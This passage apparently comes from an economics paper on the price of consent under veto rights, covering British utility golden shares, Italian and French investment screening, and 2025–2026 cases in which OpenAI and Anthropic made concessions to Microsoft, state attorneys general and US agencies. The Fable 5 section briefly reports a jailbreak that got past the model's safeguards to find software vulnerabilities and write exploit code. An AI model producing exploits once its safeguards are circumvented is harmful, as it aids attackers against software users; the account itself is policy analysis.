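A firm may also choose a worse project to avoid needing consent. If the factory cost $4 billion, it would produce a total gain of $6 billion, but the firm would keep only $1 billion of that after paying for consent. The firm would do better with a smaller plant that needs no consent and from which it gains $2 billion. For similar reasons, a firm might borrow at a high rate instead of issuing shares, or sell slightly less of its business than the articles define as material. Skrzypacz (2004), in *Bargaining under Asymmetric Information and the Hold-up Problem*, adds that people may choose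 investments whose value is harder for the other side to judge, even if they produce less in total.

### British utilities after their special shares ended

One way to measure such costs is to see what changes when a veto is removed. Britain gave up its special shares in most of the water and sewerage companies of England and Wales in January 1995, and in the twelve regional electricity companies that March. *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), Oxera's study for the European Commission, examines what followed.

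Nearly all the electricity companies soon merged or changed owners, but only four of the ten water companies had done so by the end of 2000. Analysts had expected this difference because water companies had to borrow for large investments and faced a stricter regulator.

Share prices did not jump on the day the government's special shares in the electricity companies expired, since investors had known the date for years. The price changes on December 14, 1994, are more informative. That day the conglomerate Trafalgar House said it might bid for Northern Electric. Northern's shares rose 10 percent, after allowing for movements in the wider market, and those of the other eleven companies rose by an average of 6.6 percent. The next day the government said it would not give up its special shares early, and Northern's price dipped.

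This is good evidence that the 15 percent cap on shareholdings had kept bidders away and cost shareholders the premium that a bidder usually pays. It reveals little about whether ministers had used the shares to extract anything. Oxera recorded takeovers and prices but not ministers' private requests, and prices would have risen in the same way even if no minister had ever asked for a favour.

The government also kept other powers over these companies. In March 1995 the electricity regulator said he was considering tighter price controls, and the companies' shares fell an average of 16 percent in a day. Trafalgar House's bid lapsed three days later. In April 1996 the government blocked bids for two of the companies, Midlands and Southern Electric, in Southern's case because of concerns about competition.

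Oxera also compared six European companies with special rights to similar companies without them. Four tended to do worse, at least in operating measures such as labour productivity, but the cement maker Cimpor and the airports operator BAA did better. Oxera drew no firm conclusion from this and gave more weight to a study of 99 privatised companies by Boardman and Laurin (2000), which found that golden shares reduced long-run share returns. Bortolotti and Faccio found no significant discount, so the question remains open.

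### Improving the fallback

The hold-up part of the price of consent depends on the gap in value between the project and the firm's fallback. A firm can narrow that gap by arranging a bank loan before it seeks consent to a share issue, or by buying machines that it could use elsewhere. Often the cheapest precaution is to seek consent before spending money on the project.

Since 2022, companies in Italy have been able to consult the government about a deal before making a full filing. White & Case's *An introduction to the Italian Golden Power Law* (2026) explains that a company can describe the deal before signing it, and the government should say within 30 days whether the law covers the deal and, if so, whether the deal is clearly harmless. According to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), 175 of the 835 filings in 2024 used this procedure. The protection is incomplete because the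 company must make a full filing if the government does not reply, and any ministry involved can insist on one even after a favourable answer.

A merger contract can also improve or worsen the buyer's fallback. It might let the buyer withdraw without penalty if a government's conditions would cost more than a stated sum. Sellers often want a "hell-or-high-water" clause instead, in which the buyer promises to accept whatever conditions the authorities impose. This makes the sale more certain, but it weakens the buyer's position in negotiations with a government that knows about the clause. The Italian government would normally know, because filings there normally include a copy of the agreement.

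Another approach is to set the conditions for consent before the firm invests. The minister could promise to approve the factory if the firm keeps 500 jobs in the region, and the firm could then decide whether to build on those terms. Standard theory gives reason to doubt such contracts when the two sides can renegotiate later. Hoppe-Fischer and Schmitz (2009), in *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?*, tested this with 490 people, in a setting where one person's investment directly benefited the other. Option contracts, which fix terms that one side may later choose to use, significantly improved the incentive to invest. A government is harder to contract with than a participant in an experiment, because the next minister may not feel bound by the promise.

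### Deadlines

In an earlier example, a minister could charge $4.25 billion for consent by delaying a project that did no harm, even though blocking it would cost the government $1 billion in taxes. Suppose the articles now treat silence as consent after 45 days. The firm can wait, and the minister must either refuse openly and lose the $1 billion or let the project through. If neither side expects to deal with the other again, the price of consent falls to zero. The minister can still credibly refuse a project that would do $3 billion of harm, so the deadline does not weaken the veto where it is needed.

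In Italy, a deal may go ahead if the government has not acted within the review period, normally 45 days, whereas in France the minister's silence counts as a refusal. The French Treasury's *FAQ Foreign Direct Investment Screening in France* (2023) gives a limit of 30 business days for a first review and 45 more for a second. A French minister can therefore still block a deal by doing nothing, but the investor knows when to give up and turn to its fallback. French law also limits the grounds for refusal to doubts about the investor's character and cases where no conditions would protect the country well enough.

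A deadline constrains officials less when they can easily pause it. Italian officials can pause theirs by asking for more information, so an official who wants more time has a reason to ask another question. Italy's rules for 5G networks are stricter, allowing one such request to the company, for at most ten days, and one to third parties, for at most twenty.

The order of decisions also affects the government's leverage. After the UniCredit case, the European Commission began legal proceedings against Italy in November 2025 over its use of these powers in banking. Italy responded in January 2026 by agreeing not to use them on a financial deal until the European Central Bank and the Commission had finished their reviews, according to White & Case. This stops the government from pre-empting those bodies, but it also means the government decides last, when the bank has spent the most and has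 the least time left to look for an alternative.

### Fewer triggers and public reasons

Each trigger gives the holder a chance to bargain. According to Fortune (2025), the triggers for U.S. Steel include moving the headquarters and any reduction or delay in $14 billion of planned investment. The investment trigger could matter more than all the others, because companies revise their investment plans far more often than they move their headquarters.

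A drafter can often move a trigger closer to the event that would cause harm. Italy used to review loans secured by a strategic company's shares. In December 2025 its highest administrative court held that such a loan needs no review if the borrower keeps its voting and other rights until it defaults. The lender must still get clearance before it takes over the shares. The government can therefore still stop an unsuitable lender from gaining control, but it has lost a chance to bargain with every company that wants to borrow this way. The ruling may not apply to defence companies.

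A short list of decisions that need consent leaves gaps that a firm's lawyers will look for. Italy deals with this by looking at the substance of a deal rather than its legal form. That makes evasion harder but the list less predictable, and a firm unsure whether it needs consent may bargain for it anyway.

If the holder must give written reasons for refusing, the firm can challenge them and voters can read them. An unjustified refusal then does the holder more harm, which raises k, the holder's loss from refusing in the price formula. With equal bargaining power, each extra $1 billion of k lowers the price by $500 million. Concessions need to be published too, because a minister who gets what they want never has to refuse, and so never has to give reasons.

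Italy does not publish its decisions, although it often announces the important ones, and its annual report to Parliament gives statistics without details of the deals. The agreement behind the U.S. Steel share is not public either, according to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, so outsiders have to rely on the company's summary in a press release.

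Publishing refusals can help a holder that wants a reputation for toughness build one faster, because every firm can read about them. Publishing the reasons as well helps to limit this, because readers can then tell whether the holder is blocking dangerous deals or firms that will not pay.

### Who holds the veto, and for how long

In the battery maker's case, the minister could ask for the old plant to stay open because the minister cared about jobs as well as foreign takeovers. An agency responsible only for preventing foreign control would have gained nothing from keeping the plant open. Giving the veto to such an agency therefore removes much of the motive for linkage, even if the law has no rule about conditions.

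The U.S. Steel share is nearly the opposite, because its holder, the president, also decides on tariffs, government contracts and much else that matters to a steelmaker. The departments that will inherit the veto also have broad interests, and they answer to the president.

An independent holder of a blocking right may be too ready to refuse. It loses no taxes or votes when a factory goes unbuilt, so it might block a very valuable project to avoid a small risk. Its mandate should therefore require it to weigh what other people would lose if it refused.

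An expiry date on a veto helps the firm because it can wait instead of paying for consent. Suppose a project is worth $10 billion and loses a tenth of its remaining value with each year of delay. If the veto has one year left, the firm can wait and still have $9 billion. If the firm and the veto holder split the gain from avoiding the delay equally, and the holder is indifferent to the project itself, consent costs $0.5 billion. With five years left, waiting would leave the firm with about $5.9 billion, and consent would cost about $2 billion.

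Bidders for British electricity companies seem to have reasoned in this way. In December 1994 the press reported talk of buying 14.9 percent of Northern Electric, just under the cap, and waiting for the special share to end. A fixed end date also gives the holder less reason to make a refusal that hurts itself, because fewer later requests remain for that refusal to influence. However, some of the dangers a veto guards against continue after it ends. If the holder can extend the veto, it can demand concessions in return for agreeing not to, so the decision to extend should belong to someone else, such as a legislature.

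### What the holder should know

Even an honest holder will block good projects if it cannot judge them. *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, by Ali and colleagues, gives an eight-policy example in which the responder can judge a proposal one time in four. Only about a third of proposals pass, although most would benefit both sides.

Each policy in the example gives the proposer some gain x and the responder 2 − x, so both benefit whenever x is below 2. The average x is 1, and 86 percent of policies picked at random would benefit both. But the largest x among eight policies averages about 2.7, so a responder who always accepted the proposer's favourite would lose about 0.7 on average. With three policies or fewer, the largest x averages below 2, so always accepting would benefit the responder on average.

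In equilibrium, a responder who cannot judge the proposal accepts just rarely enough to restrain the proposer. If it always accepted, the proposer would choose selfishly too often. If it always refused, the proposer could succeed only with policies that an informed responder would accept, so refusing would be a mistake. As the number of available policies grows, almost every proposal benefits both sides, but the approval rate falls towards 25 percent, the chance that the responder can judge.

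Both sides therefore gain if the holder learns more, up to a point. In the eight-policy example, this holds until the holder can judge about two-thirds of proposals. As the holder learns more within that range, a proposer that has to search for workable policies also searches harder, because more of its proposals will pass. Beyond that range, the holder accepts everything it cannot judge, and more scrutiny only hurts the proposer.

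A drafter could instead require the firm to submit several options. If the responder can never judge the policies and must pick blindly, it will accept a single proposal when the proposer has up to three policies, and will choose from a list of two when the proposer has up to six. But with eight policies and the original one in four chance that the responder can judge them, requiring a list of two lowers the approval rate from about a third to a quarter. The proposer can include one policy to satisfy an informed responder and one for itself, so a responder that cannot tell them apart refuses both. When the proposer has a great many policies, the list must include at least 37 percent of them for the responder to trust it.

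The responder in this model cannot ask for payment, so information only helps it judge. Once a holder can charge for consent, it may use the same information to decide how much to ask for. Nguyen and Tan (2026), in *Profiling and Endogenous Valuation*, study a seller who learns something about a buyer's cost of investing. Their model also fits a holder that sells consent.

Suppose consent is worth $4 billion to a firm with ordinary machines and $10 billion to one with special machines. The special machines cost between $1 billion and $5 billion, depending on the firm, with every cost in that range equally likely. Each firm buys its machines first, and the holder then names a price for consent without seeing which kind the firm bought. Every firm should buy the special machines, since they add $6 billion in value and cost at most $5 billion. But if every firm did, the holder would always ask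 for $10 billion, and the firms would lose all they had spent on the machines.

| What the holder knows about a firm's costs | Firms that buy special machines | Holder's average gain ($ billion) | Firm's average gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40% | 4.00 | 0 |
| Nothing | 40% | 4.00 | 0.32 |
| The mix of information best for firms | 40% | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| The mix of information best for the holder | 56% | 5.64 | 0 |

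The holder gains nothing from knowing everything about the firms, because firms that expect it to charge the full value have less reason to invest. Complete secrecy is not best for the firms either, because both sides gain if the holder can recognise firms whose special machines would be expensive. Those firms have probably not bought the machines, and the holder loses the deal if it asks a firm without them for $10 billion. Recognising firms whose machines would be cheap only lets the holder charge them more, which discourages them from buying the machines.

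Lau (2008), in *Information and bargaining in the hold-up problem*, finds a similar balance when the two sides bargain only once, with an intermediate level of secrecy working best. When they can bargain repeatedly, complete secrecy is best. Nguyen and Tan (2019), in *Information control in the hold-up problem*, distinguish secrets that protect a firm's incentive to invest from secrets that cause deals to fail, and show that the second kind can be removed while keeping the first.

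For a veto, this suggests telling the holder how a project would affect the interest the veto protects, but not how much the firm would gain or how poor its fallback is. Current practice does not separate these two kinds of information. Italian filings generally include a business plan or the reasons for the deal, and French investors cannot withhold trade secrets from the officials who review them. Reviewers need some of this material to assess the danger, but an outside expert could read it and send the holder only an assessment of the harm. That would fail where the firm's gain is the holder's loss, as with the redistributed amount in *When Should Control Be Shared?*, because the assessment would also reveal the gain.

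### Whether to ban side conditions

The most direct remedy is to forbid the holder from attaching any conditions to its approval, but this would also prevent useful compromises. In the earlier example, a merger would gain the firm $6 billion and do the government $1 billion of harm. A government that could only approve or block the merger would block it, and the two sides would lose a joint gain of $5 billion. If the firm could remove the harm for $0.5 billion, for example by keeping a defence unit separate, both sides would want the government to be able to ask for that.

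A ban on bargaining can help when the veto holder has bargaining power. In the factory example, where the minister takes half the return, an effective ban would save a project worth $4 billion. *When Should Control Be Shared?* argues that where an outsider has a veto, limits on bargaining "can only be harmful", but the holder in its model has no bargaining power, so there is no hold-up for a ban to prevent.

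A narrower rule would allow related conditions and forbid unrelated ones. France comes close, since its conditions must be justified by the need to protect public order, public safety or national defence, and proportionate to that need. A condition about the defence unit would pass this test, and one about the battery maker's old plant probably would not. But the rule would also prevent the earlier exchange, in which a government accepted a harmful merger because the firm kept a plant open, and both the government and the firm were better off. Such exchanges help the firm only when the holder has a real objection that no related condition can meet. This is probably less common than cases where the holder has no serious objection but sees a chance to ask for something, though nobody has counted how often either happens.

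The rule also has to cover concessions that firms offer, because a minister who is forbidden only to demand them can wait for the firm to volunteer. A firm that badly needs consent will often guess what the minister wants. Nippon Steel itself apparently proposed the golden share in U.S. Steel.

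## What AI developers have given to obtain consent

The cases in this section involved an investor, two state attorneys general and several parts of the federal government, each of which could block something that OpenAI or Anthropic, both US developers of frontier AI, wanted to do. None of the cases involved a state veto share. What the two companies gave and refused to give is the best evidence so far of how an AI developer behaves when it needs someone's consent.

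### OpenAI's recapitalisation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. By 2024 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit company, which OpenAI wanted to turn into a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation has a stated social purpose but can sell ordinary shares.

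Investors were waiting for OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank could withdraw $10 billion if OpenAI had no deal by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI could have kept its old structure, but that was a poor fallback because the company needed so much new money.

Microsoft, which had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, was the biggest holdout in its restructuring, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Microsoft Is Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025). Only Microsoft, OpenAI insiders and other early investors had a direct say in approving the restructuring, The Edge Singapore reported. A permanent refusal would have hurt Microsoft, because its investment would lose value if OpenAI ran short of money. But Microsoft could keep negotiating for longer than OpenAI could. The talks dragged on over Microsoft's rights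 to OpenAI's technology, its exclusive right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and a clause that tied some of these rights to the arrival of AGI.

The two companies settled on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft backed the new structure and ended up with about 27 percent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel must verify the claim. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

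Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and its rights no longer cover OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI can now serve American national security agencies through any cloud provider and release some models for anyone to download.

Microsoft wanted to protect its investment, and the stake clearly serves that purpose, since it replaces a claim Microsoft already had on the for-profit company. The other terms are harder to classify. Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so longer rights to them protect what it paid for but are also valuable in themselves. OpenAI gets computing power for the money it spends under the Azure contract, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in the same deal, so the contract is not clearly a side payment. Its real cost to OpenAI is the difference between its terms and the best ones available elsewhere,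 which outsiders don't know.

The two attorneys general had a different kind of power. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's supervises charitable assets, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business there. Either could object to the plan, presumably by suing, and few investors would put in billions while a court might still undo the conversion.

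OpenAI made its largest concession to the two attorneys general's offices before either had approved or refused anything. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that idea in May 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and both offices.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent a year reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization, with help from outside lawyers and an investment bank. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her conditions for not objecting. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of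 a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit, rather than the state, also gets access to the company's models, research and staff. All of these concessions relate to Jennings's job in the review, which was to protect the charity and its mission.

California's Attorney General obtained similar terms in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27. But in the first numbered term, OpenAI agrees to keep the nonprofit's headquarters in California and to have the new company's headquarters there too. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to move either. In the preamble, the two sides mention thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and say that the company will keep hiring and generate tax revenue in California.

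A supervisor of charities has some reason to care where a charity is based, since California might lose its authority over an organisation that moved all its business and assets elsewhere. The headquarters promise may therefore have been meant to protect charitable assets, but the language about hiring and taxes has little to do with that purpose. Delaware's published conditions include no similar terms, though that proves little, because Delaware's authority comes from OpenAI's incorporation there and doesn't depend on where its offices are.

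The promise is also weak, because it is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission. OpenAI could leave if its directors decided that the mission required it. If OpenAI had no plans to move, it gave up very little by making the promise, and an elected official gained something that voters would notice.

Under the agreement, the company now also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, change its mission or, with some exceptions, issue shares that carry votes for directors. The attorneys general used their power over one transaction to secure a lasting veto for the nonprofit, much as Washington used its approval of the U.S. Steel takeover to get one for itself. Critics who spoke to CalMatters doubt that this veto will restrain anyone and see many ways the for-profit company could end up in charge, according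 to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). One reason for doubt is that the same people can sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. California required only the chair of the safety committee and, within a year, one other director to serve on the nonprofit's board alone.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

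Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It could fall back on its older models, which stayed available, but they could not compete with the newest models for long.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile actors would do the same.

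Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It tested other models on the same material and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other researchers who had the Amazon report could easily check it. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that officials had not done so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

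The government lifted its controls in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Semafor also reported that officials had worried about Mythos partners with close links to China. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

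By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks harmful ones. The classifier stops the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Anthropic's customers bear some of the burden.

Anthropic also made broader commitments. When a new model significantly advances capabilities that matter to national security, the company will give government evaluators expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and have its technical staff work alongside them. It will report serious jailbreaks to the government quickly. It will also set up dedicated teams to work on "shared government priorities", provide significant computing capacity for government testing and research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

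Only the new proposals in this list could be concessions Anthropic made to get Fable back, because a promise to continue existing work requires nothing extra of a company. Anthropic describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals but does not separate the two. It had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years. In April it had briefed officials on an earlier version of Mythos, given government partners access, and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

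Most of the commitments also relate to the worry that a model could help attackers. Officials who worry about that have good reason to test the model early and to hear about jailbreaks. It is less clear whether the teams and the computing capacity relate to it. "Shared government priorities" could mean research on safeguards, as the surrounding text suggests, but officials could later ask the teams to work on other things. The value of the computing capacity depends on the amount, which Anthropic did not disclose.

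### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved customers. This was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". OpenAI agreed and released the model to the approved customers on June 26. Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred way to release models in the long term.

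The wider release came on July 9, after testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

The White House denied that OpenAI had needed its consent. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes an official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and reports that the official pointed to an executive order of June 2 that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. Formally, the government had no veto over GPT-5.6. But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), citing Politico, notes that Anthropic had refused a request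 to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the government imposed the export controls. Lutnick also reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. OpenAI therefore had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, and waiting two weeks was less risky than ignoring it.

OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, and officials had already seen what the new model could do, so the company's cooperation was not purely a response to what had happened to Anthropic. The staggered release was a related concession, since it limited access while the government tested the model. It is impossible to tell whether the "many changes" were better safeguards or something the government wanted for other reasons.

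### The offer of a 5 percent stake

On July 2, while OpenAI was still waiting for the wider release, news emerged that it had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, which cites the Financial Times. Altman had reportedly raised the idea with President Trump, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, two of whom were also dealing with him over GPT-5.6.

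If the proposed stake in OpenAI was a payment for consent, it was plainly unrelated to security, like the share of Nvidia's revenue. Owning a twentieth of OpenAI would not make its models harder to misuse. It might weaken the government's judgement on security, because the government would lose money as a shareholder if it delayed a product. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* makes a similar point, and quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who saw the proposal as a "political move" to win favour.

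But Altman first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025, before the delay, and OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper in April 2026. Under his plan, every leading American developer would contribute the same share of its equity to a public fund modelled on the one that pays Alaskans a dividend from oil. This would probably need an act of Congress, which makes it an awkward way to secure a release date. The talks were at an early stage, and Altman later said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies".

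The timing therefore does not show that the delay caused the offer. The two could still be connected despite the idea's earlier history, since a company that needs a favour may well bring up an old idea that it knows the other side likes. Trump had said in June that he was looking at ways to give the public a stake in AI companies. The answer depends on whether OpenAI pressed the idea harder after the delay began, which nobody outside the talks seems to know.

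### The Pentagon and the limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead during talks about a new deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

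The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on February 24, 2026, between the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

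Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

Both sides thus complained about a veto. Anthropic's was narrow and written into the terms of its own product, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. The Pentagon could always avoid it by buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Anthropic had no comparable way to avoid the designation, which it told the courts put contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars at risk.

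The demand was related to the Pentagon's power as a customer, which could reasonably ask for a product without restrictions and refuse to buy anything else. In that sense, the restrictions that Anthropic dropped during the talks were related concessions. The designation is a different power, which Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Using it to win an argument over contract terms is linkage, unless the terms themselves made Claude dangerous to rely on.

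The courts have split on that question, partly because Anthropic had to challenge the Pentagon's actions under two laws in two places. On August 27 the federal district court in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under the first law had no proper basis. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and was relying instead on a loss of trust in Anthropic. The court noted that Hegseth had threatened in the same meeting to declare the company both essential and a danger. It also noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator wrote to Amodei in an email about a contract, "I think we are very close here".

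On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed the kind of security risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable such models are.

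On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

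After all this, the Pentagon still had not obtained the two concessions it wanted. Anthropic had told the court that dropping those limits would undermine its founders' purpose in creating the company. Under the price formula, Anthropic would have lost more by conceding than it gained from the contracts, so no price would have benefited both sides.

### Extraction or security

| Who could block | What the developer gave or discussed | Related to the purpose of the power? |
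|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27 percent of the new OpenAI company | Related |
| Microsoft | Longer rights to OpenAI's technology, and a panel to verify AGI | Unclear |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's purchase of $250 billion of Azure services | Unclear |
| Delaware and California | Nonprofit control, safety powers, and the nonprofit's access to models | Related |
| California | OpenAI's headquarters | Unclear |
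| California | Statements about hiring and tax revenue | Unrelated |
| Commerce Department | Anthropic's new classifier, early access for testing, staff for evaluations, reports on jailbreaks and work on standards | Related |
| Commerce Department | Anthropic's teams for "shared government priorities" and computing capacity | Unclear |
| White House and Commerce Department | Staggered release of GPT-5.6 | Related |
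| White House and Commerce Department | OpenAI's "many changes" | Unclear |
| White House and Commerce Department | A 5 percent stake in OpenAI | Unrelated, if it was meant to buy consent |
| Pentagon | Most of Anthropic's restrictions on military use | Related to buying the product |
| Pentagon | The last two restrictions, which Anthropic refused to drop | Disputed in court |

One can read the federal cases as officials using vague fears to extract what they wanted from companies that could not risk a delay. The Fable directive supports this reading. It came without a detailed explanation, soon after Anthropic had turned down an informal request, and concerned a technique that apparently revealed no capability that a weaker model lacked. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much broader aim than fixing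 a jailbreak.

The government may also have gained an expectation that developers will consult it before releasing a model, which could be more valuable than any item in the table. Trump's executive order rules out mandatory approval of new models. Yet after two weeks in which Anthropic could not sell its best models, OpenAI waited for the government before releasing its own, and Altman spoke of how much smoother the process would be "next time". Officials had created this expectation with a single use of export controls, without a new law or a veto share.

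The security reading is that officials were responding to a real danger in a field without settled rules. Amazon, an Anthropic partner, was among the companies that had warned them about the jailbreak. Anthropic itself said Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards, and an official who learned that someone had got past them could sensibly have acted before measuring the damage. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had fixed the problem that prompted them. It asked much the same of OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, so a grudge against Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

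The security reading fits the known concessions over Fable and GPT-5.6 better. A government seeking to extract benefits would probably have obtained money, discounts or political favours, and the only recorded example is the doubtful case of the 5 percent stake. But the record comes mainly from the companies and officials involved, who both had reason to describe whatever they agreed as security work. Altman's unexplained changes could alter this conclusion if anyone disclosed them.

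The extraction reading is stronger in the Pentagon dispute. The ban that Hegseth announced covered all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, even those unrelated to the military, and fear of sabotage in military systems could not justify that. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a supplier who reserves a say over lawful operations is itself a risk, and complains that the San Francisco court gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. On that view, the friendly email of March 4 was consistent with the Pentagon's position, because a new contract would have removed the risk. This is a fair argument for buying from another supplier, but it does not explain why a defence contractor should be unable to use Claude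 for its payroll.

### Why the government settled over Fable

Anthropic had clear reasons to settle. It had just filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and investors would have worried about a company whose products the government could switch off. Its main competitor was also about to release a new model.

The government was under pressure too. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned publicly that restricting the best American models went against the president's strategy for beating China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. A venture capitalist called the government's new role "hugely bearish" for AI companies. Officials in Europe and other allied countries complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. Federal agencies wanted Mythos for themselves and were among the first to get it back.

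Chinese competition weakened the government's position in two ways, both of which lowered the price of its consent. More and more customers were using Chinese models that anyone could download, so every week of the block risked sending more business abroad. This raised k, the holder's loss from refusing, in the price formula. Two security evaluations also found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If attackers could get similar help elsewhere, keeping Fable offline prevented less harm, which lowered h.

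They also made delay more harmful to the government. As an invented example, suppose that each week of the block made Anthropic lose 9 percent of what it stood to gain and the government only 1 percent. Under the rule for alternating offers, the government would get 90 percent of the joint gain. If criticism and lost business raised the government's weekly loss to 3 percent, its share would fall to 75 percent. The pressure was visibly growing in late June, and the Commerce Department's spokesman stressed how quickly the department had worked.

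The Pentagon faced much less of this pressure. Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns, and within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply it. Because it had another supplier, the Pentagon could let the dispute continue for months.

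## What a state veto share in an AI developer could be traded for

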